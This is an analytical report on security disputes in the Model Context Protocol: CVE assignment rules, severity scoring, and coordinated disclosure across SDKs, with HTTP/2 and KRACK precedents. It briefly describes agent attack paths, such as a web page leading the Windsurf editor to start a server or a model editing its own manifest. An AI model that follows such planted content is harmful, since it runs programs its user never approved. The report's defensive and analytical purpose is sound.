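- **A manifest**, so that the SDK starts only servers declared in advance. This would stop a stranger from typing a command into a web form. It wouldn't have helped Windsurf's users if the model could edit the manifest as easily as it edited the configuration file.
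- **A "dangerous mode" flag** that developers must set before using commands that could vary. The SDK receives the same text whether the developer or a stranger wrote it, so it can't tell when the flag is needed. OX's own sample code sets the flag on a call with a fixed, harmless command. If every stdio program needs the flag, developers will copy it without thinking.
- **Verification of packages in marketplaces.** OX submitted a harmless test package to 11 registries and nine accepted it, so this is a real gap, but the registries would have to close it.

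The flag still seems worth adding, or at least a prominent warning in the function's documentation. Developers would see it as they write the risky line, and reviewers could search for it. The benefit is modest, much smaller than OX advertises. According to VentureBeat's reconstruction of Anthropic's argument, stronger restrictions would either break a transport whose purpose is to launch local programs or move the attack into the program it launches. The failure of the two allowlists supports this argument.

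MCP's maintainers can't dismiss a report merely because developers have to do part of the work, and they haven't always dismissed such reports. On 20 October 2026 the project published five advisories for its TypeScript SDK. *MCP-SDK* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that for three of them, installing the update isn't enough. In one case, servers accepted login tokens meant for a different service, and developers have to change a setting as well as update. The flaws affect programs that communicate over HTTP, but not servers that use only stdio. They seem to differ from the OX case in that a stranger could defeat a protection the SDK was supposed to provide.

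### Applying the CVE rules

If someone requested a CVE ID for the stdio behaviour itself, GitHub would normally decide first, because MCP's IDs come through its CNA. The CVE Program's current rules took effect in August 2026 and aren't retroactive, so they cover only how a CNA should treat such a request today.

Under rule 4.1.1, if a supplier determines that its product has a vulnerability, CNAs should agree. This covers LiteLLM, DocsGPT and the other products whose makers accepted the report and issued a patch. No equivalent rule applies when a supplier denies a flaw, so Anthropic's description of the behaviour as "expected" is evidence of the design's purpose but doesn't bind the CNA. Anthropic may not have been the supplier, since Tom's Hardware notes that it had already given MCP away by then. This matters little in practice because the project's security policy takes the same position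 as Anthropic.

It is harder to decide whether the SDK has an insecure default. Under rule 4.1.3, CNAs should treat insecure default settings as vulnerabilities, particularly if they are surprising, poorly documented or directly exploitable. CNAs may exempt defaults that are widely known and consistently well documented. They also shouldn't treat an authorised user's well-documented change to the settings as a vulnerability.

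LangFlow clearly fails this test, because any visitor could obtain a token and run a command. A person who adds a server on their own laptop is making an authorised change, so that isn't a vulnerability. The SDK is less clear. It runs nothing until a developer supplies a command, so "insecure default setting" is an awkward description. OX could reply that the missing check is itself the default, and that Anthropic advised caution only after receiving the report. Before then, the specification described the subprocess but didn't warn about it. On balance, the SDK probably falls outside the rule, and more clearly now than in January 2026.

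This judgement can change. Rule 4.1.13 allows CNAs to recognise new vulnerabilities when technology or attitudes change, and gives plain-text protocols as an example. Designers intended these protocols to work without encryption, and people accepted this for years.

A supplier's CNA can delay an ID but cannot veto it. Rule 4.2.1 gives the CNA with the most appropriate scope the right of first refusal. If that CNA finds no vulnerability while the issue is still secret, the person asking for the ID has to open a dispute. Once the issue is public, the question goes to a Root, an organisation that oversees other CNAs, if the CNA refuses or doesn't respond within 72 hours. If the Root finds a vulnerability, it must direct another CNA to assign an ID within 72 hours of learning about the refusal. OX could have used this route for the SDKs after 15 April, but its published accounts don't mention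 a request, and no Root appears to have ruled on it.

Under rule 4.4.3, a CNA that can't reach a clear decision after a reasonable effort should err on the side of assigning an ID, so that people can identify and discuss the issue. The confusion over LiteLLM's ID is an argument for assigning one here, since people who wanted a name for the stdio behaviour wrongly used LiteLLM's. But the rule doesn't apply to a CNA that accepts MCP's trust model, because that CNA has no doubt about the decision. An ID might also lead scanners to flag every program that uses an official SDK, including those whose users start only servers they chose themselves, and no update would clear the warning.

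Anyone who disagrees with the outcome can challenge it under rule 4.6. CNAs should first try to resolve the disagreement with the parties, and after that it goes through the CVE Program's formal dispute procedure. A CNA can also leave a record in place and mark it "disputed", in which case it must add an explanation, and members of the programme must show this when they display the record. If GitHub or a Root did assign an ID to the stdio behaviour, a disputed record would probably be the result. It would at least give both arguments in one place. (How many IDs such a flaw should get is a separate question, which depends on whether there is a safe way to use the feature.)

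### Changes since the report

The stdio design appears unchanged. On 1 May, VentureBeat found that the cautionary note was the only change, and in August OX's announcement still described the root cause as unaddressed. Kale (2026), in *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential*, agrees with Meiri that the July revision of the specification shifted security work onto developers, the opposite of what OX wanted. The October advisories for the TypeScript SDK didn't alter stdio either.

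The subject is still open, however, since MCP's Security Interest Group lists the isolation of stdio processes as a topic it shares with the transports working group. Developers can also act on their own, as llmist did by adding an allowlist to its client.

If the SDKs do change, the maintainers should announce it prominently, even if they still deny that the old behaviour was a vulnerability. *Researchers Warn OpenCode Quietly Patched Critical RCE Flaw* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the makers of OpenCode, an AI coding agent, fixed a critical flaw without announcing it, and that researchers at Pillar Security warned that users of vulnerable versions didn't know they were at risk. The CVE rules may unintentionally encourage silent fixes. If a supplier changes a default to address a vulnerability, then under rule 4.1.3.6, CNAs are supposed to agree that one existed. A supplier that wants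 to avoid a CVE ID therefore has a reason to call the change routine hardening, or to say nothing.

### A test for triagers

A triager, the person who sorts incoming reports, can resolve most disputes over whether intended behaviour is a vulnerability by asking which security promise the behaviour broke, who relied on that promise and who can fix the problem most easily.

The promise can be explicit or implicit, but the triager should be able to write it down in one sentence. "Visitors to this website can't run programs on its server" is a promise, even if nobody published it. "The SDK is secure" is too vague to be one. The triager should then identify someone who relied on the promise and was harmed when it failed. A user who deliberately runs a command on their own computer hasn't lost any protection.

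The difficulty of a fix and the disruption to people whose working programs would break affect who should act, but not whether there is a vulnerability. A fix is easier for whoever has the necessary information. For example, a web application can identify the user who entered a command, whereas the SDK receives only the command.

| Case | Promise broken | Who relied on it | Cheapest fix |
|---|---|---|---|
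| A user knowingly adds a harmful server on their own laptop | None | Nobody | None needed, though the host could warn more clearly |
| A visitor runs a program through LangFlow's settings | Visitors can't run commands on the server | The operator and other users | LangFlow restricts who can add servers, and which ones |
| A web page leads Windsurf to start a new server | Reading a page doesn't start programs | The person using the editor | Windsurf shows the command and asks first |
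| An application passes a stranger's command to the SDK | None by the SDK, but the application broke its own | The application's operator and users | The application checks the command, and the SDK adds a warning |

In the last case, the SDK's triager should not accept the report as a vulnerability in the SDK, but should forward it to the application's maker and open a public proposal to add the warning. If careful developers keep making the same mistake after the warning is added, the triager should reconsider that decision, because the behaviour would then count as surprising under rule 4.1.3.

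## Assigning CVE identifiers and severity scores

Once a CNA accepts that a flaw is a vulnerability, it must decide how many CVE IDs to assign. A bug in one product nearly always gets one. A flaw connected with a specification could get a single ID that every affected maker cites, or a separate ID for each affected program. The choice determines which programs a scanner flags, and people tend to read it as a ruling on who is at fault, as they did with LiteLLM's ID.

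The CVE Program's current rules deal with the question in three places. Together they form a decision tree:

1. Is the product affected only because it uses a vulnerable library? Then the library's ID covers it. Updating the library doesn't create a new vulnerability, and the product's advisory should cite the library's ID (rule 4.1.11).
2. Do several products contain the same vulnerable code? Then they share one ID. If they don't share the code, or the CNA can't tell, each should get its own (rule 4.2.13).
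3. Is the product vulnerable because it uses another product's functionality or specification? Then the CNA asks whether there is a secure way to use it (rule 4.2.14):
   - If there is none, the CNA must assign a single ID.
   - If there is one, the CNA must assign an ID to each known vulnerable implementation.
   - If the CNA is uncertain, it should assign separate IDs anyway.

The decision tree for assigning CVE IDs usually leads to many IDs. A CNA can give a specification a single ID only if it is confident that nobody could follow the specification safely. Reporters use nearly the same test to decide whether the specification is defective, so the existence of one safe, conforming implementation affects both who should be told about the flaw and how many IDs it gets.

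Vercel's mcp-handler, a package for building MCP servers, shows how the library rule works. Versions before 1.1.0 accepted old releases of MCP's TypeScript SDK that could leak one client's data to another (CVE-2026-25536). GitLab's *GHSA-w2fm-25vw-vh7f* (2026) reproduces the mcp-handler notice, which cites the SDK's CVE ID and states that the flaw is not in mcp-handler itself. The notice has a GitHub advisory number but, as the rule recommends, no CVE ID of its own. Scanners can still tell mcp-handler's users to update. The notice is dated 1 April, eight weeks after the SDK's CVE record, so anyone who watched only mcp-handler's advisories may have learned of the problem late.

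### Rapid Reset and MadeYouReset

The tree's third question is harder, and HTTP/2 offers two well-documented cases. HTTP/2 lets a client send many requests over one connection, each in its own stream, and either side can cancel a stream at any time. Servers limit how many streams a client can have open. CERT/CC explains that many servers stop counting a stream as soon as either side cancels it but keep processing its request. An attacker who repeatedly opens streams and gets them cancelled can exhaust such a server without exceeding the limit.

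In Rapid Reset (2023), the client cancels the streams. The flaw received one ID, CVE-2023-44487, although it affected many products. *The CVE program's new rules* (2024), by Semgrep, a company that makes code-scanning tools, describes this as an ID for the protocol. Under the current tree, that looks like a mistake. Semgrep notes that the flaw didn't affect every use of HTTP/2 and that no single fix removed it. According to a statement HAProxy gave CERT/CC, its widely used traffic-balancing program resists reset-based attacks because it enforces its limit on the streams it has actually allocated. A secure way to use HTTP/2 therefore existed, and each known vulnerable implementation should have had its own ID. The current wording took effect in August 2024 and isn't retroactive, although Semgrep identifies counterparts in the 2020 version. The single ID did at least give administrators one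 number to search for.

MadeYouReset, which three researchers at Tel Aviv University reported in 2025, has the server, rather than the client, cancel the stream. The client triggers this by sending malformed or rule-breaking messages. Several servers were already safe. Go's standard library limits how many requests run at once, however their streams end, and lighttpd closes its connection to the program doing the work. The IETF's HTTP working group called the problem "an implementation issue" rather than a protocol flaw, and pointed out that the specification already warns that an invalid request can cause a reset.

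With a secure way available, the tree calls for one ID per vulnerable implementation. What happened was a mixture. CERT/CC's note uses a generic ID, CVE-2025-8671, for the flaw as a whole, alongside six IDs for particular products, including Apache Tomcat, Eclipse Jetty, Netty, Undertow and IBM WebSphere. Fastly and Varnish used the generic ID for servers that apparently don't share code, although rule 4.2.13 recommends separate ones. The suppliers' answers to CERT/CC don't line up:

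| Supplier | Status under the generic ID | Product IDs it marks as affected |
|---|---|---|
| Apache Tomcat | Affected | Tomcat |
| Red Hat | Not affected | Tomcat, Jetty, Netty, Undertow |
| SUSE | Affected | Tomcat, Netty |
| Netty | Affected | None |
| Fastly | Affected | None |

Someone who searched only for the generic ID would conclude that Red Hat's products were safe, but Red Hat had reported being affected under four other IDs. Netty marked its own product's ID as "unknown", probably because it answered in May 2025, before that ID was in use.

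CONTINUATION Flood, another HTTP/2 flaw, followed the tree more closely. According to Semgrep, CNAs assigned dozens of IDs to affected products and none to the protocol. Three related HTTP/2 flaws were thus handled in three different ways, so MCP's maintainers can't expect much consistency from precedent.

### Applying the tree to MCP

Each vulnerable product in the request-forgery reports should get its own ID, as Google's did, because the five servers have unrelated code and other servers fetch URLs safely. If JPMorgan's flaw had come from the AWS project that the bank forked, both versions would share one ID. CNAs shouldn't assign IDs to products that were never publicly available, and a record that covers only hosted services must carry a tag saying so.

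In the stdio dispute, the number of CVE IDs depends on which code one considers vulnerable. Developers can use the feature safely by writing the command into the program, so each product that lets a stranger choose the command gets its own ID. This matches the IDs in OX's list. But if OX is right that the SDKs are at fault, products built on the same SDK share the vulnerable code, and rule 4.2.13 allows them only one ID between them. Many of the existing IDs would then be duplicates.

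Even on OX's view, MCP wouldn't get a single CVE ID, because the Python and TypeScript SDKs are separate code and each should get its own. An ID for the whole protocol would require showing that nobody can use stdio securely, which is false. On a careful reading of the rules, separate product IDs also seem right, because each maker wrote its own settings page and could fix it without any change to the SDK.

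Rule 4.2.12 recommends a single ID when a CNA is unsure whether two issues can be fixed independently, but other rules recommend separate IDs when it is unsure about shared code or secure use. A CNA that is unsure whether the SDK's behaviour and a product's settings page are one problem or two can therefore justify one ID or several, depending on how it describes its doubt.

Login discovery in MCP is a harder case, because a client that refuses private addresses may fail in a company whose login server is internal. It is unclear from the rules whether a method that breaks some legitimate uses still counts as a "secure way". If the CNA is uncertain, it would assign separate IDs to the clients known to be vulnerable.

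### The case against many IDs

Semgrep objected in 2024 that the phrase "secure way" of using a specification was unclear and that "independently fixable" was too vague to be useful. The CVE Program has since revised the rules twice without changing "secure way". A workable definition might be that a secure way exists if an implementation can obey every MUST, offer the feature to its ordinary users and still avoid the flaw. Login discovery would probably meet this definition, because a client could block private addresses by default and let a company's administrator permit the company's own login server.

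The other objection is that separate IDs hide a shared cause. Ten records for ten products look like ten unrelated mistakes, and a maintainer deciding whether to change an SDK may never see them together. Members of the CVE Board's mailing list argued about this in 2016. Brian Martin, writing as "jericho", complained that it is confusing to apply 20 different patches "for the same vulnerability". Chandan Nandakumaraiah replied that CVE exists to name vulnerabilities, not fixes, and compared them to hurricanes, which keep one name however many rescue missions they require. Martin answered that either method would do if the programme applied it consistently, though he thought one ID suited academics and separate IDs suited system administrators. The thread ends in agreement that a flaw in a protocol's specification should get one ID and that implementations with different code should get separate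 ones, preferably with cross-references (Pascal, 2016, *Re: CNA Rules Announcement*).

Administrators' needs should take priority, which favors a separate ID for each product, because products are what they patch. If one ID covers 20 products, an administrator who has updated three of them can't tell from the ID whether the work is finished. Separate IDs make it harder to see that the products share a flaw, but cross-references recover most of that information. Rule 4.1.14 already says that CNAs should explain how IDs are related when this is useful, and it nearly always would be for a flaw that recurs across MCP servers.

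Even with cross-references, a program that nobody has examined gets no ID and looks safe, because Rule 4.2.14 covers only *known* vulnerable implementations. Most MCP programs are probably unexamined. For these, a public advisory from the specification's maintainers, with a test that developers can run, would help more than another CVE ID.

### What a record must contain

A CVE record must name a product and the type or cause of the flaw, and include a description in English and a public reference other than the record itself. The reference has to be online by the time the CNA publishes the record, so the advisory can't come later. The rules also recommend listing the fixed versions and classifying the cause with the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a standard catalogue of software mistakes.

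OSV's *CVE-2026-25536* (2026) gives these details for the SDK flaw behind the mcp-handler notice. The last column below shows what a record might contain if an MCP revision required clients to send the user's access token to any address a server named.

| Item | The SDK flaw | A hypothetical specification flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier and product | LF Projects, MCP TypeScript SDK | LF Projects, MCP specification |
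| Affected versions | 1.10.0 to 1.25.3 | 2026-07-28, as worded on a stated day |
| Fixed version | 1.26.0 | The next revision |
| Type or cause | Race condition (CWE-362) | Insufficiently protected credentials (CWE-522) |

The rules on record contents do not exclude specifications, and rule 4.2.14 refers to the "specification of another Product". But scanners compare records with the software installed on a machine, so a record that named only a specification would match nothing. The CNA should therefore also list the SDK versions that implement the unsafe rule, and it can mark unchecked products as "unknown". The generic MadeYouReset record also names ordinary products, such as SUSE's Enterprise Module for Development Tools in the GCVE copy.

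### Calculating a severity score

Most records also have a score from 0 to 10 under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). In version 3.1, the base score comes from eight choices about the flaw, which analysts write as a string called a vector. In OSV's entry for CVE-2026-25536, the vector begins AV:N/AC:L, meaning the attack works over a network and has low complexity. The table below lists all eight choices. The standard assigns a fixed weight to each choice except scope, which determines which formula applies and the weight for privileges.

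| Metric | Choice | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Attack vector (AV) | Network: the attacker can be remote | 0.85 |
| Attack complexity (AC) | Low: no special conditions | 0.77 |
| Privileges required (PR) | Low: an ordinary account is enough | 0.62 |
| User interaction (UI) | None: nobody else has to act | 0.85 |
| Scope (S) | Unchanged: the harm stays under the same security authority | – |
| Confidentiality (C) | High loss | 0.56 |
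| Integrity (I) | Low loss | 0.22 |
| Availability (A) | No loss | 0 |

The calculation combines the three kinds of harm, scales the result, and adds a figure for how easy the attack is:

1. Combined harm = 1 − (1 − 0.56) × (1 − 0.22) × (1 − 0) = 0.6568
2. Impact = 6.42 × 0.6568 = 4.217, reported as 4.2
3. Exploitability = 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.62 × 0.85 = 2.835, reported as 2.8
4. Base score = 4.217 + 2.835 = 7.052, rounded up to 7.1

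The standard rounds only at the end, whereas adding the reported figures, 4.2 and 2.8, would give 7.0. Both the standard's score and this sum fall in the "high" band, which runs from 7.0 to 8.9.

For a specification, the three judgements about harm are the least reliable part of the score, because they depend on what the tools can do. Suppose a flaw in MCP let anyone with an ordinary account call another user's tools. On a server that only looks up the weather for the user's home town, the attacker learns a little and changes nothing (C:L/I:N/A:N), so the score is 4.3, or medium. On a server whose tools can read, alter and delete a company's files (C:H/I:H/A:H), the same attack on the same flaw scores 8.8, close to critical.

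Libraries raise the same difficulty, which the CVSS user guide partly addresses by telling analysts to assume a reasonable worst case. That works for a library that decodes images, but an MCP tool can do almost anything a program can. Nearly every serious flaw in the protocol would therefore score close to the top, and the scores would no longer help tell them apart. CVSS also lets operators adjust a score for their own environment. They are the right people to do it because they know which tools they have connected, but many will just read the published score.

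The CVE rules don't require a score, so a CNA could leave it off the specification's record and score each product separately, but an unscored record may get little attention. It is probably better to give a worst-case vector and state its assumption about the tools, ideally with a second vector for a server that can only read public data.

A score can also decide whether a report stays secret. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, have accepted low- and medium-severity reports only as public issues since 26 October 2026. They reserve the private channel for high and critical flaws. A similar rule for a protocol would be risky, because a reporter who tested the weather server would rate the flaw low or medium and publish it, even though it endangers the company's files.

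### CVE volume and the National Vulnerability Database

CNAs published 109,348 CVE records in 2026 up to 5 December, based on the sum of the monthly counts in Epoch AI's *Cyber vulnerabilities* (2026). They published 47,801 in all of 2025. They published 17,223 in November 2026, nearly six times as many as in November 2025. The 2026 count passed 66,000 in September, the total forecasters had expected for the whole year, according to Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000* (2026).

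Cornelißen reports that Josh Bressers of the security company VulnCheck attributes most of the rise to people using AI to search for flaws. Some of the rise reflects new records for old flaws, which Help Net Security notes GitHub and VulnCheck have also been adding. Attacks have grown more slowly. Hinton (2026), in *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says*, cites an October comparison by Cisco's Talos unit in which published vulnerabilities were up 105% on the year, while additions to the US government's catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities were up 37%. VulnCheck puts the share of vulnerabilities that attackers exploit at a steady 1.4%.

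The National Vulnerability Database (NVD), run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), used to check every record and enrich it with a severity score and a list of affected products. It couldn't keep up, even though its staff enriched nearly 42,000 records in 2025. Since 15 April 2026, NIST has given some records priority (NIST, 2026). These cover flaws in the catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities, and flaws in software that the federal government uses or that counts as critical under a presidential order (The Hacker News, 2026). NIST still lists other records but doesn't schedule them for enrichment, and it moved its backlog from before March into the same category. It also no longer routinely adds its own score when the CNA has supplied one. Anyone can ask for an exception by email.

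An MCP server maintained by one volunteer will rarely meet these criteria, though the official SDKs might, because federal agencies run MCP servers. For most agent software, scanners will therefore probably use the CNA's first version of the record. A wrong product name or a missing version range may stay there until someone complains. Reporters can reduce the risk of such errors by supplying the exact package name, affected versions, CWE class and scoring vector.

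In August, NIST asked for public input on modernising the National Vulnerability Database (NVD) (Poireault, 2026, *NIST Seeks Public Input on AI-Ready NVD Modernization*). In September, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) set out a framework for better CVE data (Mascellino, 2026, *CISA Charts New "Quality Era" for Global CVE Program*).

A high severity score no longer does much to narrow down which vulnerabilities to fix first. Epoch AI counts 7,995 high or critical vulnerabilities in November, almost half of that month's records. A CISA directive from June requires federal agencies to base their deadlines on four other questions, which Cornelißen recommends to everyone: whether the system is reachable from the internet, whether attackers are known to be exploiting the flaw, whether they can fully automate the attack, and whether it gives them partial or total control.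 In the worst case, agencies have three days to fix the flaw. The question about reachability covers a fact about the deployment that a base score omits. For an agent, operators should also ask which tools the attacker could use and what those tools are allowed to change.

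## Coordinating fixes across independent implementations

Administrators can use a CVE record to identify a flaw, but someone still has to write the fix. If ten teams' independent implementations share a flaw, the first team to publish a patch shows attackers where to look in the other nine implementations.

CERT/CC's *Multiparty CVD* distinguishes vertical from horizontal supply chains. In a vertical chain, many products include the same vulnerable library, and its maintainer writes a fix for all of them to adopt. In a horizontal chain, several makers have the same flaw in code they wrote separately, so each has to write its own fix. A flaw in both the Python and TypeScript SDKs for MCP involves both kinds of chain. The two SDK teams each write a fix, as in a horizontal chain, and then everyone who builds on either SDK has to update, as in a vertical one.

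CERT/CC considers protocol flaws a particularly bad case for coordination because makers test their products for compatibility with the specification or a reference implementation, so usually every product that supports the feature needs fixing. Its example is SNMP, a protocol for monitoring network equipment. In 2002 a test suite exposed flaws in many SNMP products, and CERT/CC still ranks the case among the most complex it has coordinated. Copying causes similar trouble even when the specification isn't at fault. CERT/CC found more than 23,000 Android apps that didn't protect their encrypted connections properly and had to deal with thousands of makers, some of whom had evidently made the same errors in parallel.

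### From first contact to publication

The international standards ISO/IEC 29147, on disclosing vulnerabilities, and ISO/IEC 30111, on handling them, cover the basic exchange between a finder and a vendor. Both mainly address vendors and two-party cases. *Guidelines and Practices for Multi-Party Vulnerability Coordination and Disclosure* (2020), from FIRST, an international association of security response teams, extends the guidance to cases involving more parties. ISO and IEC published a technical report on multi-party disclosure, TR 5895, in 2022.

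Coordination begins with finding out who is affected. FIRST uses the term "peer vendors" for makers who implement the same technology independently, and it describes two cases in which nobody checked on the peers properly. In 1999 the DNS server djbdns already had a defence against a weakness in the DNS protocol. People discussed the defence on public mailing lists, yet many other DNS servers lacked it until 2008, when someone demonstrated a practical attack. The other case is httpoxy, a vulnerability in the way web servers pass requests to programs. Someone discovered it in 2001 and others rediscovered it many times, but nobody investigated it widely until an exploit appeared in 2016. That investigation led to 14 CVE IDs.

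When more than a few parties are affected, they need a coordinator. CERT/CC's *How to Coordinate Vulnerability Disclosures* warns that point-to-point communication scales badly. Ten makers would need 45 lines of contact to communicate directly with each other, but only ten to communicate through a coordinator. FIRST adds that if several coordinators are involved, they should choose one to lead.

The next decision is whom to tell about the flaw, and when. Implementers who have to write a fix need the details early. Those who will adopt somebody else's fix can do little until it exists, but they also need time to test it. CERT/CC's *Troubleshooting Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* points out that it is unfair if some affected vendors get advance notice and others learn of the flaw from the news. But the chance of a leak "grows dramatically as more parties are added", so telling everybody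 early is risky too. FIRST describes a compromise for large cases, in which a public notice names the product and the publication date but gives no hint of how to exploit the flaw. The maintainers of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, published such a notice on 28 April 2016, five days before releasing several high-severity fixes.

The guides leave room for judgement on the disclosure date. Many researchers give vendors 90 days, but FIRST recommends no set period, according to PortSwigger's *Best practice playbook expanded to include clear comms, safe harbor clauses*. CERT/CC advises shorter embargoes for larger cases. It would extend an embargo for a cooperative vendor with a reasonable explanation for its delay, but it wouldn't wait indefinitely for one that isn't making progress. Vendors that finish early may want to publish before the rest are ready. CERT/CC's *Response Pacing*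 suggests reminding them that they will deal with the same parties again, and that a vendor that repeatedly releases early probably won't be notified next time.

Finally, everyone needs a plan for a leak. A December 2015 draft from a working group convened by the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration, NTIA (2015), lists three states of an embargo: intact, publicly leaked and silently leaked. It rates a silent leak as worse than a public one because vendors keep waiting while attackers already know about the flaw. CERT/CC tells participants to end the embargo at once if the flaw becomes public or anyone sees attackers using it, and to publish whatever advice they have. FIRST suggests that groups which share secrets could expel a member who leaks. CERT/CC doesn't recommend punishment but leaves everyone free to choose whom to work with in future, so the two policies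 may have much the same effect in practice.

### KRACK and the early OpenBSD patch

The best-known test of these rules on a flaw in a standard is KRACK, which Mathy Vanhoef of KU Leuven in Belgium found in WPA2, the protocol that protected most Wi-Fi networks in 2017. When a device joined a network, it exchanged four messages with the access point. After receiving the third, it installed an encryption key and began counting the packets it sent. If the access point received no confirmation, it sent the third message again. A device that accepted the repeat reinstalled the same key and restarted the count, so it reused combinations of key and count that the encryption required to be unique. An attacker could cause this by blocking the confirmation, and then decrypt some of the traffic.

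Windows and Apple's iOS were largely unaffected by this form of the attack because they violated the standard by ignoring the repeated message. A proper fix was fairly simple, since a device could refuse to reinstall a key already in use and still communicate with older equipment, but every maker of Wi-Fi software had to implement it. KRACK received ten CVE IDs, one for each variant of the attack, and each ID covered products from many vendors.

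| Date in 2017 | Event |
|---|---|
| About 14 July | Vanhoef begins telling makers whose products he has tested |
| 15 July | He tells OpenBSD, a free operating system with a reputation for security |
| 28 August | CERT/CC, which has taken over coordination, notifies vendors widely |
| 30 August | OpenBSD releases a patch without explaining what it prevents |
| 16 October | Vanhoef and the vendors publish |

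According to Vanhoef's Q&A page on the attack, OpenBSD's leader Theo de Raadt objected that having to write a fix and then withhold it for a month discourages open-source developers. Publication was then planned for around the end of August. As a compromise, Vanhoef let OpenBSD patch the flaw silently. He later called this a bad decision, because others could have rediscovered the flaw by studying the patch, and said OpenBSD would in future be notified of flaws closer to the end of an embargo.

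OpenBSD's developers could fairly answer that they had permission. They had also never hidden their position, since NTIA's draft had named OpenBSD two years earlier as a vendor that will not wait for embargoes. The arrangement was reasonable while publication was due within days of the patch. It became risky when the date moved to October, because the patch was then public for 47 days while most other vendors were still working on their own. No known attack resulted. Releasing a patch that early would be riskier in 2026, because language models can read every change to a well-known project and suggest what it is meant to prevent.

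### MCP's rule for its SDKs

Under the Model Context Protocol (MCP) security policy, the maintainers of whichever SDK receives a report must check whether other official SDKs have the same flaw and work with those teams "so that fixes and advisories can be released together". This is the right rule for a horizontal chain, and MCP is better placed to follow it than the Wi-Fi industry was, because its maintainers belong to one project and use the same reporting system. They also have private channels for security incidents, limited to designated maintainers and moderators.

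Coordination has had mixed results so far. The longest series of matching advisories concerns DNS rebinding against servers on a developer's own machine. A malicious website points its domain name to the visitor's computer, so the browser sends the site's requests to an MCP server meant only for local programs. The server can detect this by checking the Host header, which contains the domain name the browser requested, or the Origin header.

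OSV's *CVE-2025-66414* (2025) covers the TypeScript SDK, and GitLab's *CVE-2025-66416* (2025) covers the Python SDK. Both date from 2 December 2025, as the rule intends. The Go, Java and Rust SDKs took another four or five months, according to OSV's *CVE-2026-34742* (2026), GitHub's *GHSA-8jxr-pr72-r468* (2026) and GitHub's *GHSA-89VP-X53W-74FX* (2026) respectively.

| Official SDK | Advisory | Days after the first two | What was wrong |
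|---|---|---|---|
| TypeScript | 2 December 2025 | 0 | Protection off by default |
| Python | 2 December 2025 | 0 | Protection off by default |
| Go | 2 April 2026 | 121 | Protection off by default |
| Java | 7 April 2026 | 126 | No check of the Origin header |
| Rust | 6 May 2026 | 155 | No check of the Host header |

All five SDKs had the same basic flaw, although the code and the exact omission differed. Each let developers start a local HTTP server that answered any website able to redirect its own domain name to that server. The MCP specification already required a defence. Corgea's *Java-SDK has a DNS Rebinding Vulnerability* reproduces the Java notice, which quotes the rule that servers MUST validate the Origin header and describes the SDK as violating it. It also lists Spring AI, a framework for Java developers, as safe because it validates the header itself. The specification was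 therefore sound, and the SDK teams were the right people to notify.

After the December notices, attackers had four months and all the information they needed to test the other SDKs. It is unclear whether this broke the rule, because the policy page doesn't give the rule's start date. Go's advisory came out on 2 April, Java's on 7 April and a fixed version of the Rust SDK on 9 April. The close timing suggests that somebody had finally checked the other SDKs, although it could be a coincidence.

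Rust's advisory came 27 days after its fix. During that time the fix was public, but developers who wait for a security alert before updating had no reason to install it. FIRST gives an extreme example from OpenSSL, whose developers fixed a bug in June 2015 but did not recognise it as a vulnerability until May 2016. Anyone who kept up with new releases was safe eleven months before those who patched only flaws with CVE IDs.

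The Rust advisory links to the TypeScript, Python, Go and Java notices as the same class of vulnerability, and the other advisories should do the same. The Rust advisory doesn't mention C#, though, which has a Tier 1 SDK, so a reader can't tell whether C# was safe from the start or whether nobody looked. Listing every official SDK as "affected", "not affected" or "not yet checked" would take the maintainers little effort and would reveal an unfinished check before an attacker found it.

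The Python SDK needed another fix. CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-59950* (2026) reports that an older WebSocket transport in the SDK still checked neither header until version 1.28.1. The record appeared on 15 July 2026, 225 days after Python's original advisory. People may have overlooked the transport because it was deprecated, but programs could still use it. A check across SDKs has to include every transport in each one.

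### The two task advisories

The clearest case against the rule in practice concerns tasks, an experimental feature that lets a client start a long job and collect the result later. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-3481* (2026) describes the flaw in the Python SDK. The default handlers looked up a task by its identifier and kept no record of the session that had created it. A client didn't have to guess an identifier, because the command that lists tasks returned everyone's. It could then read other clients' results, cancel their jobs or take messages meant for them. Those messages disappeared on delivery, so the intended recipient never saw them.

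The TypeScript flaw, CVE-2026-111767, was one of five that the project disclosed on 20 October. According to Cornelißen, experimental tasks were not tied to the session.

| | Python | TypeScript |
|---|---|---|
| Advisory | 15 July 2026 | 20 October 2026 |
| First affected version | 1.23.0 | 1.24.0 |
| Fixed version | 1.27.2 | 1.32.0 |
| Who is exposed | Servers that call `enable_tasks()` | Servers that use a `taskStore` |

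Both SDKs let a client act on a task without first checking that the task belonged to the client's session. The SDKs don't share code, so two teams made the same design mistake separately, and the CVE rules rightly give it two IDs. Details may differ, such as whether a TypeScript client could also list everyone's tasks, but the shared cause matters for coordination because anyone who had read the Python advisory would have known what to try against the TypeScript SDK.

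The TypeScript advisory came 97 days after the Python one. The Python team had probably known about the flaw for longer than that, since CVE Program's *CVE-2026-52870* (2026) shows that GitHub reserved the ID on 8 June, 134 days before the TypeScript advisory. If the maintainers followed their own policy, they asked in June or July whether TypeScript had the same flaw. Either nobody asked, or somebody did and the Python team published without waiting for TypeScript. Both would be failures, though publishing first could be defended if the TypeScript team had shown no progress.

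A fix may have seemed less urgent because developers had to switch the feature on and the July revision of the specification replaced it with an extension. In its assessment in the Python record, the US cybersecurity agency reported no known exploitation and described the attack as not automatable. The TypeScript maintainers may also have held the fix back to release it with four others. Servers that used the feature were still exposed to the flaw, which is rated high severity in both notices.

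Version 1.27.2 of the Python SDK also fixed another session flaw that is easy to confuse with the task flaw. According to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-3482* (2026), the SDK accepted requests on an existing session without checking that they came from the user who had opened it, though an attacker first had to obtain the session's random identifier. The task flaw concerns which session owns a task, so a match with one flaw doesn't indicate a match with the other.

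The experience with the SDKs is also a reason to keep security releases small. Version 1.24.0 of the TypeScript SDK fixed the DNS rebinding flaw but introduced the task flaw, so developers who updated promptly to get the fix were exposed to the new flaw if they used tasks. FIRST recommends that security updates contain no new features where possible, partly because users hesitate to install an update that might break something.

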